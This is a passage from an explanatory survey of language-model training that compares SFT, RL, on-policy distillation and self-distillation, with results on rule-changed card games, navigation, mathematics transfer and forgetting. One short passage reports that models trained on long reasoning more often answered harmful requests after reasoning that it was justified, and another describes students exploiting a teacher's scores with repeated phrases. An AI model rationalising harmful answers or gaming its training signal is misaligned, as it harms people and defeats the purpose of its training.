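A model that has memorised the training rule still writes 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 in the test, and the checking program rejects it because no card in the hand is worth 10. Every test hand contains a face card, because hands without one have the same solutions under both rules.

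In the second task, V-IRL, the model navigates street views of real cities. In training it turns by compass direction, but in the test it may only turn left, right, slightly left or slightly right. If the route includes the instruction "Turn right to face northwest", the correct action changes from "northwest" to "right". One overtrained model still answered "northwest", although the instruction included the word "right".

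### Training and scores

Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, with SFT. They then continued training one copy with SFT and another with RL, using the same estimated amount of computation for each. The SFT copy learned from prompts that were each paired with one correct answer. For the card game, an answer lists the cards, their values and the formula, with no reasoning. The RL copy used PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives, and had up to five attempts at each hand. After a wrong attempt, the checker added a message to the prompt for the next one. The model earned 5 points for a correct formula and lost between 1 and 3 for an error.

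On the trained rule, SFT generally did about as well as RL, except in the card game with pictures, where it never exceeded about 30% success at any setting the researchers tried. The table shows results under the changed rules, as the percentage of hands solved or of single navigation steps taken correctly.

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
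| Cards, pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL raised scores by only 3 to 11 points. SFT's decline accounts for 65–88% of the final gap in every row, so the main question is why SFT did harm. A model can also get single steps right without completing the route. With pictures and changed directions, models trained with either method completed no more than 1% of routes.

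The researchers also kept the rules fixed and changed the visual input. Training on black suits with RL raised success on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. Training in New York with RL raised success on routes in cities around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That test has only 18 routes, so SFT's decline is one route and RL's gain is eleven.

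Part of RL's advantage seems to come from the repeated attempts. With the same computation, RL added 0.5 points under the changed card rule when the model had one attempt per hand and 6.0 points when it had ten.

RL also depended on the first round of SFT. When the researchers applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed. Given a hand of cards, the base model might start writing a Python program to search for a solution and run out of space, so the checker found no formula to reward. SFT taught the model the output format that RL needed. But after too much SFT had reduced a navigation model to under 1% accuracy with the new directions, RL could not restore its performance.

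Chu and colleagues tested whether the data was the cause by repeating SFT on the card game with prompts that included failed attempts and the checker's messages. Performance under the changed rule still fell. They concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself rather than its data. But this experiment varied only the attempts, and the face cards still counted as 10 in every example.

The test may also be flawed. In the sample prompt printed for the changed rule, face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, but in the prompt's description of the output format they still count as 10. If the actual prompts had the same contradiction, the test would have penalised any model that followed the format description, and a model trained to count face cards as 10 would be especially likely to do so.

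### Varied rules and worked reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, kept the ordinary SFT loss and changed the examples. They first reproduced the failure with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which solved 71% of hands under the trained rule and none under the changed one. They then built a "fake" test in which the prompt announced a new rule but the checker still applied the old one. The model scored 68%. It could still play the game, but it was ignoring the sentence that defined the rule. (Qwen2.5-7B scored only 1% on the fake test, so this explanation doesn't fit every model.)

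The model can ignore that sentence without doing worse in training, because the sentence never changes. The researchers therefore varied it, making face cards worth 8 in one example and 9 in another, or making the jack, queen and king worth 7, 8 and 9. Separately, they replaced the bare answers with worked reasoning. The table gives Llama's success rates in percent.

| Training | Face cards 10 (original rule) | Face cards 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
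|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed rule, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT, varied rules, answers only | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, fixed rule, worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT, varied rules, worked reasoning | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| RL after brief SFT on worked reasoning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Varying the rules raised success from 0% to 64% when face cards were worth 5, but only to 6% under the rule that Chu and colleagues had used. Their rule requires the model to read a new instruction and also to calculate with numbers above 10, which it never did in training. Varied rules fix the first problem, and worked reasoning largely fixes the second. In this game, worked reasoning also got the model to apply the stated rule.

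The puzzle game Sokoban separates the two problems more cleanly. The model pushes boxes with the commands up, down, left and right, and the test renames these commands without making the puzzle harder. Trained with fixed names and answers without reasoning, Llama solved 92% of puzzles under the old names and none under new ones. When training used random words as command names, it solved 85–91% under new names. Training with worked reasoning but fixed names reached only 21–43%, so reasoning alone doesn't ensure that a model follows its instructions. The navigation test also replaces the permitted commands, but Lin and colleagues did not repeat it.

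With both changes, SFT did better than RL on every card test in the table except the one with five cards. However, the worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, after RL training on the same games. The researchers sampled 16 of its answers per question and kept the correct ones. The experiment shows that teacher forcing can pass on a skill that generalises, but it relied on an RL-trained model for the examples. The researchers also chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

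### Longer training on mathematics

Under a fixed card rule, longer SFT reduced accuracy on new rules. In the repeat by Lin and colleagues, this accuracy usually rose briefly and then collapsed. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that longer training can have the opposite effect when the examples contain long reasoning. They trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with verified solutions written by Qwen3-32B, then tested them on other subjects.

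After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere and was worse at following instructions. This matches the usual complaint about SFT. Over eight passes, scores on code, science and instruction following fell at first, then recovered and passed the base model's. Answers became very long while scores were down and shortened afterwards. A study that stops after one pass may therefore be measuring a temporary drop in performance.

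The table compares training sets after eight passes, with scores in percent.

| Training data | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (code) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval (constraints) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, full reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same, final solutions only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| The same problems, human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
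| Countdown, full reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle also used in the look-ahead experiments, is similar to the card game. Training on Countdown solutions with full reasoning also improved the model's performance on science questions and programming. Ren and colleagues attribute this to general habits such as checking a result and going back after a dead end. Training on the human solutions made the model worse at nearly everything, so a researcher who used only those would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise. Model size also mattered, as a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the same mathematics data.

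The habit of persisting can also transfer to situations where it isn't wanted. After training on full reasoning, models more often answered harmful requests after reasoning that doing so was justified, for example because the purpose was educational.

SFT scored higher than GRPO on all five reasoning benchmarks when both used the same base model, questions and number of updates. This doesn't establish that SFT is better, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and SFT presumably had a larger model's reasoning to copy. The comparison also tests transfer between subjects, which is different from following a changed rule.

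### Matching the number of answers

RL usually trains on many more answers than SFT does. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to draw eight answers to each mathematics question, while the usual SFT dataset has one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method and tested the models on 12 benchmarks, mostly outside mathematics. The base model averaged 33.8 and the RL model 43.8.

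They then varied the source and number of SFT answers. The answers came from either Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or the RL-trained copy of Qwen2.5-7B. The larger datasets had about 138,000 answers, the same total as in RL, of which about 98,600 were wrong.

| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per question | As many answers as RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained copy | 38.7 | 43.7 |
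| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

When SFT used the RL-trained copy's answers in equal numbers, it achieved 9.9 of RL's 10 points of improvement. The best mixture, with 10% of its answers from Qwen3-14B, scored slightly higher than RL, but the lead is about as large as its standard error, and each score comes from a single training run. The results were similar for Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 42.5 with RL and 42.6 with the best mixture.

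Extra computation doesn't explain the benefit of more answers, because repeating a smaller set until the computation was about equal gave lower scores than using the full set once. In Ren and colleagues' tests, however, eight passes over 2,500 examples worked better than one pass over 20,000. Their examples contained long reasoning from another model, which may take several passes to learn, whereas most of the benefit in the table came from answers by a close relative of the trained model. Hou and colleagues made only one pass over most of their datasets, so they may have underestimated how much the model could learn from Qwen3-14B's answers.

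Including more answers per question also covers more ways of solving a problem. The researchers had a language model label the methods in each answer, and it found 138 in total. The dataset contained 101 of these methods with one answer per question from the RL-trained copy, and 132 with eight. Models trained on the larger sets used the rare methods more often in other subjects and got more questions right with them.

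But the averages probably exaggerate the original gap. About 70% of RL's lead over SFT on single answers from Qwen3-14B comes from two of the 12 benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and a variant of it. The SFT model scored about 1% on each, although guessing among MMLU-Pro's ten options would score about 10%. It probably gave its answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, as T0 often did on classification tasks. Without those two benchmarks, RL averages 44.7 and SFT 41.7, a gap of 3 points instead of 9.

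### How much of the gap comes from the loss

As with REINFORCE in the captioning experiments, RL applies the teacher-forcing update to the model's own answers, but reverses the update for answers that score worse than expected. A comparison of RL with SFT therefore usually varies the loss, the source of the answers and the number of answers together.

The loss alone seems to explain little of the gap. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, teacher forcing raised the probability of 98,600 wrong answers, which RL would lower, and still came within 0.1 points of RL. The RL penalty had already shaped the model that wrote those answers, though, so the penalty may have had an indirect effect. In the card game, better examples took Llama from 0 to 89% under the changed rule with the ordinary loss.

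Changing the loss can still help when the data is poor. Lin and colleagues added a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values. When Llama was trained on Sokoban with fixed command names, the strongest penalty raised its success under new names from 0 to 48–67%, but lowered it under the old names from 92% to 77%. Training with varied names gave better results under both old and new names. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) review many methods that instead give each token its own weight in the loss. They point out that it is difficult to distinguish a hard reasoning step from noise using only a token's probability or loss.

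Data explains most of the failure under changed rules. If the rule never varies in training, the model can learn to ignore it, and answers alone don't show how to handle larger numbers. RL on a fixed rule has the first problem too, and what it teaches can also be narrow, as the IFBench experiments with limits outside the trained range showed. RL may have done less damage here because it reinforces answers the model already gives, and so changes the model less. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this inside the network, where SFT quickly added many specialised features and RL made smaller changes that continued throughout training. But that comparison doesn't show whether the difference comes from the loss or from the source of the answers, because SFT copies reasoning written by another model.

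The model's own outputs matter most for transfer from mathematics to other subjects. When the number of answers and the loss were the same, training on answers from the RL-trained copy gave scores 7 points higher than training on answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B. The data doesn't always have to be close to the trained model's own outputs, since Llama learned the card game well from a Qwen model's reasoning. But in both studies, the SFT data that produced results matching RL came largely or entirely from a model that had already been through RL. A developer who wanted to skip RL would need another source of equally good answers.

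## On-policy distillation: teacher feedback on the model's own answers

On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own answers, and a teacher model supplies a target at every token. Teacher forcing also gives the model a target at every token, but on prefixes that someone else wrote. RL trains on the model's own prefixes, but it usually gives only one score to a complete answer.

### Asking the expert at every step

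The method descends from an algorithm for robots and games. Behaviour cloning usually lacks examples of how to recover from a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the missing examples with an algorithm they called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the learner on recordings of the expert.
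2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of them.
4. Add the expert's answers to all the earlier data, retrain the learner and go back to step 2.

Scheduled sampling has no equivalent of step 3, so its target may not fit the prefix. If a translation model had written "Do" instead of "We", under DAgger the translator would show it how to continue after "Do".

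DAgger's guarantee depends on how well the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate in the situations it gets itself into, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. Over $T$ steps, the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by at most about $uT\varepsilon$ plus a constant. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, $u=3$ and 1,000 steps, this bound is 3 plus the constant, compared with 1,000 for behaviour cloning. But if a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

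Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from further back.

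Their third test, reading handwritten words letter by letter, is closest to language modelling, because each prediction becomes an input to the next. Accuracy was 83.6% when the training input always contained the correct previous letter and 85.5% with DAgger. A model that ignored the previous letter scored 82%. DAgger's gain here is small compared with its gains in the games, probably because the image of each letter contains most of the information needed to identify it.

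### The objective

Few people would agree to say what should come next after every prefix of every answer a model writes. A language model can do this with little compute, since it computes its probabilities for all positions of a finished text in one pass. *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (2020) applied DAgger to text generation, with a larger model as the expert, and trained the student on a mixture of its own outputs and a fixed dataset. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues trained on the student's outputs alone.

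Each training step has four parts. The student samples an answer to a prompt. The teacher reads the prompt and the answer and gives its next-token probabilities at every prefix. The program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position, and then adjusts the student to reduce the average distance. The next step starts with new answers from the updated student. With $q$ for the teacher and $\hat y$ for the student's answer, the loss is

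$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D\Big(q(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{t-1}),\;p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{t-1})\Big)\right]$$

As in scheduled sampling, no gradient passes back through the draw, which keeps training close to ordinary supervised learning.

The distance $D$ is usually a KL divergence, which can run in either direction:

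$$\text{forward: }\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p_\theta(v)}\qquad\qquad\text{reverse: }\sum_v p_\theta(v)\log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{q(v)}$$

Suppose the student has written "We" as the first word of the translation, and only three words can come next. The table compares two possible students, neither of which matches the teacher exactly.

| Next word after "We" | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
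| found | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| have | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| drive | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL (nats) | – | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | – | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Forward KL is lower for student A, which covers both good continuations but writes "drive" one time in five. Reverse KL is lower for student B, which nearly always writes "found" and almost never writes nonsense. Forward KL mainly penalises a student for missing what the teacher would write. Reverse KL mainly penalises it for writing what the teacher would not, and training with it makes the output less varied. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would score zero on both, so the choice matters most when the student is much smaller than the teacher.

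### First results with small models

Agarwal and colleagues used a T5 teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77 million to 800 million. All the students had already been through SFT, because the teacher's feedback is of little use when a student's text is mostly noise. On-policy distillation improved the students more than the usual kinds of distillation, which train on fixed texts. The gains were 2.1 times as large on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on school mathematics. The smallest student summarised better after on-policy distillation on 5% of the articles, without any human summaries, than after supervised distillation on all the articles with their summaries.

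They then distilled an instruction-tuned model using FLAN's 62 datasets. The gains on held-out tests were much smaller, about 2 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 1 on MMLU. Reverse KL did much better than forward KL here, whereas both worked well on school mathematics.

In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) independently developed a version that minimises the reverse KL of the complete answer. They measured exposure bias directly, using the excess error that Arora and colleagues had defined for GPT-2, with a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 as the student and a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 as the teacher. With SFT and ordinary distillation, the excess error kept growing as the answers got longer. With their method, it was much lower and stopped growing after about 150 tokens. One would expect this result if training on its own prefixes teaches a model to recover from its mistakes, but the method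 also changed the direction of the KL divergence, which may explain some of the improvement.

Some students scored higher than their teacher on overlap with reference answers. On one set of instructions, a GPT-2 with 760 million parameters scored 37.7 and its teacher scored 31.8. Gu and colleagues suspect that the teacher had exposure bias, since they had trained it by teacher forcing.

### Cost compared with SFT and RL

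*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, compares costs in detail. Its version uses reverse KL, but the penalty is calculated only for the token the student wrote, as $\log p_\theta-\log q$. If student A writes "drive", the penalty is $\log(0.20/0.01)=3.0$, and if it writes "found", it is −0.22, a small reward. An existing RL program can then update the student, using these numbers in place of the score for the whole answer.

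The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base by SFT on 400,000 reasoning examples, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. It then compared ways of reaching 70%. The table gives the computation for going from 60% to 70%, in units of $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations.

| Further training | AIME 2024 | Teacher's computation | Student's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on about 1.6 million more examples | about 70% (extrapolated) | 34 | 15 |
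| RL (result from the Qwen team) | 68% | – | similar to SFT in total |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 |

SFT took about 9 times as much compute as on-policy distillation if the teacher's examples already existed, and about 30 times as much if they had to be generated. Only the last row is a measurement by Thinking Machines. The SFT figure assumes that an earlier trend would have continued, and the RL comparison relies on a rough conversion from the Qwen team's GPU hours.

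The Qwen team also got better results from on-policy distillation than from RL, using about a tenth of the GPU hours. The starting model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. On GPQA-Diamond, the science test, RL reached 61.3% and distillation reached 63.3%. Other developers have since used the method for released models, including Muse Glimmer and the smallest K2-Horizon model.

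None of these figures include the computation needed to make the teacher. In a further experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for RL, and used 50 to 100 times less computation overall. RL had to find a good strategy by trial and error, while the copy only had to learn the strategy that RL ended with. On-policy distillation can therefore pass on a skill that some model already has with little computation, but it can't replace RL where no such model exists.

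Feedback on every token also lets the student learn more from each prompt. The student roughly matched the teacher's AIME score after 20 updates on a single mathematics problem, with 256 answers per update.

### Recovering lost instruction following

Further training often damages abilities that a model already has, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Thinking Machines saw this happen when it trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents. To limit the damage, the company mixed in chat data with answers written by Qwen3-8B. It then ran on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

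| Model | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored most of the model's lost ability to follow instructions, and the model kept its new knowledge. Its score on company questions rose, although this stage used no company documents.

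No mixture of documents and chat kept the IFEval score at its original level, and neither did chat data alone. In a separate test, the company trained Qwen3-32B by SFT on answers the model had just written, and its IFEval score still fell at every practical learning rate.

Teacher forcing on a model's own answers changes the model, even though it should have nothing to learn from them, because the gradient is zero only on average. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.9. The derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is −0.1 when the sampled answer contains the token and +0.9 when it doesn't. These average to zero over many samples, but each batch contains only a few, so every update moves the model slightly at random. After enough updates, the fixed answers no longer come from the current model, and training has become off-policy. If the target is the teacher's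 full distribution instead, the derivative under forward KL is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so it is zero while the two agree and moves the student back toward the teacher when they don't.

### A model shown the answer as its own teacher

Many developers have demonstrations of a new task but no stronger model to act as the teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the student itself as the teacher. In their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the teacher's prompt contains the question, a demonstration of a good answer and a request to respond in its own way. The student's prompt contains only the question. The student generates an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher improves along with the student.

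This requires a model that can use the demonstration without simply copying it. On a test of calling software tools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems without a demonstration and 100% with the matching demonstration in the prompt. With the demonstration, it also stayed closer to its original behaviour than a model trained on the demonstrations by SFT. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats with the demonstration and 1.26 nats after SFT.

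The researchers then trained the model on each of three new skills separately. Each cell below gives accuracy on the new skill, followed by the average on six older benchmarks, including IFEval and MMLU.

| Training | Chemistry questions | Tool use | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1, 65.5 | 42.9, 65.5 | 30.1, 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2, 53.4 | 63.2, 56.0 | 35.5, 60.2 |
| SFT, then distillation from the original model | 66.0, 60.2 | 63.1, 63.7 | 35.6, 62.6 |
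| SDFT | 70.2, 64.5 | 70.6, 65.4 | 40.2, 65.4 |

Models trained with SDFT learned more than those trained with SFT and lost at most one point on average to forgetting. Some individual losses were larger. After the chemistry training, the IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 66.8 with SDFT and to 35.3 with SFT. The third row shows the repair method that Thinking Machines had proposed, which here recovered only about half to four-fifths of the performance lost to SFT.

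On tool use, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained students on answers that the same teacher had written, either by SFT or by matching the teacher's probabilities. Both methods worked better than SFT on the original demonstrations, but neither did as well as SDFT. Since the teacher was the same, most of the remaining difference should come from whether the student trained on the teacher's prefixes or its own.

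SDFT also taught the model new facts about natural disasters in 2025. After SDFT, the model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed international aid, it scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after SFT.

The method uses about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes four times as long. How well it works also depends on the size of the model. On the chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with 3 billion parameters, 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion, presumably because larger models make better use of a demonstration. Student models sometimes picked up phrases like "Based on the text..." from a teacher that had been given a text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly stopped this.

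### Why on-policy training forgets less

Several studies from 2025, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) review in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. One explanation, which also fits the card game, is that many models could solve a new task, and RL tends to find one close to the original model. SFT trains the model towards the reference answers, even if it was very unlikely to give them before.

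Wang and colleagues argue that using on-policy prefixes doesn't by itself keep the change to the model small, because the size of the change also depends on the training target. In an invented example, a model solves a problem by method A 10% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails the other 80%. The smallest change that gives 80% success, measured by KL divergence from the original model, raises both methods to 40%, a divergence of 0.83 nats. A teacher that has seen a solution by method A might use A 70% of the time and B 10%. It also succeeds 80% of the time, but its divergence is 1.08 nats. A student trained to match it therefore changes more than it needs to, towards one particular way of writing the solution. Wang and colleagues proved that the excess divergence is never negative, and that it is zero only if the teacher's target at every prefix is the one that changes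 the model least.

### Where the teacher's feedback misleads

The teacher has to score prefixes that it would rarely generate itself, as the oracle did in the GPT-2 study. As a result, small students in an early study by Gu and colleagues learned to produce repeated phrases, because the teacher gave them high probabilities. To prevent this, the researchers drew each token from a mixture of the two models' distributions, weighted 20% teacher and 80% student. Without the mixture, the validation score fell from 27.4 to 22.3.

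Thinking Machines nevertheless calls reverse KL "unhackable", because a low value always means that the teacher assigns the text a high probability. The repeated phrases show that probable text can still be bad. The two groups may have had different experiences because their methods assign credit differently. Gu and colleagues reward each token partly for the tokens that follow, so a student can earn more reward by starting a loop that is easy for the teacher to predict. Thinking Machines scores each token only on its own, which removes that incentive.

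The teacher's feedback is also more useful at some points in an answer than at others. Given a trick question about how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan, a small Qwen3 student treated it as arithmetic and ignored the melting. The teacher, which solves the problem, gave large penalties to the words that began the wrong lines of thought but almost none to the wrong final answer, which followed naturally from the text before it.

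In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) estimated the update at individual tokens that would most increase the student's chance of success, and compared it with the update from distillation. The two agreed much more closely on wrong answers than on right ones, where the student needed little help and the teacher's signal was noisy. So unfamiliar prefixes are not always the worst place for feedback. The best choice of context for the teacher depended on the task and the student's ability.

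### Thinking models that stop reconsidering

A teacher that has seen the solution can harm a student that needs to search for one. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five thinking models, each with a copy of itself as the teacher, and gave the teacher the full solution to each problem. All five models got worse at competition mathematics. Average accuracy fell most for Qwen3-1.7B, from 37.2% to 30.8%, and least for OLMo-7B-Think, from 61.2% to 60.4%.

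Further tests with Qwen3-1.7B identified the cause:

| Teacher | Teacher sees the solution | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student | Yes | 30.8% |

The same larger teacher helped the student when it wasn't given the solution and harmed the student when it was, so neither on-policy training nor the short answers used in training can be the main problem. Kaur and colleagues traced the damage to words like "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", which a thinking model uses when it starts to check or revise its work. A teacher without the solution encourages these words. A teacher given the solution doesn't need to check its work, so it penalises them, and the student learns to use them less. As in the prize-box problem, the model copies an expert's confidence without having the expert's knowledge.

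The harm appeared mainly when the models could write about 32,000 tokens or more. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better, because they reached their answers sooner. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm. Turning off thinking during training avoided nearly all the harm for Qwen3-4B, which averaged 59.1% before training and 59.0% after.

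Shenfeld and colleagues had a better result with a thinking model. On medical questions, SDFT raised Olmo-3-7B-Think's score from 31.2% to 43.7%, while SFT on the same short answers lowered it to 23.5%. SDFT made the model's responses only slightly shorter. Medical questions may depend more on knowledge and less on long searches than competition mathematics does, but nobody has tested both kinds of problem with the same training.

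### Several tasks in succession

The two largest tests of learning one task after another also gave conflicting results. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on their three skills in turn. With SDFT, the model kept each skill while learning the next, but with SFT, each skill declined as soon as training moved on to another.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. They used self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a related method in which the teacher sees feedback or a correct solution. After the first stage, SDPO with a fixed teacher scored 56.4% on AIME problems, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. After all four stages, SDPO's AIME score had dropped to 34.4%, barely above the model's 32.7% before training. Its tool-use score fell to 9.9%, from 48.9% before training. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the original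 model in every category.

A version of SDPO whose teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each update did worst, and its performance fell to nearly zero after the third task. If the student develops an odd habit, these updates carry it into the teacher's weights, and the teacher then reinforces it at every token. Wang and colleagues tested a remedy on mathematics alone. They moved the teacher 40% of the way towards the student every ten updates, about the same total movement, and kept it fixed in between. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 65.3% to 71.8%. Replacing the teacher completely every ten updates gave 72.9%, and never changing it gave 71.9%.
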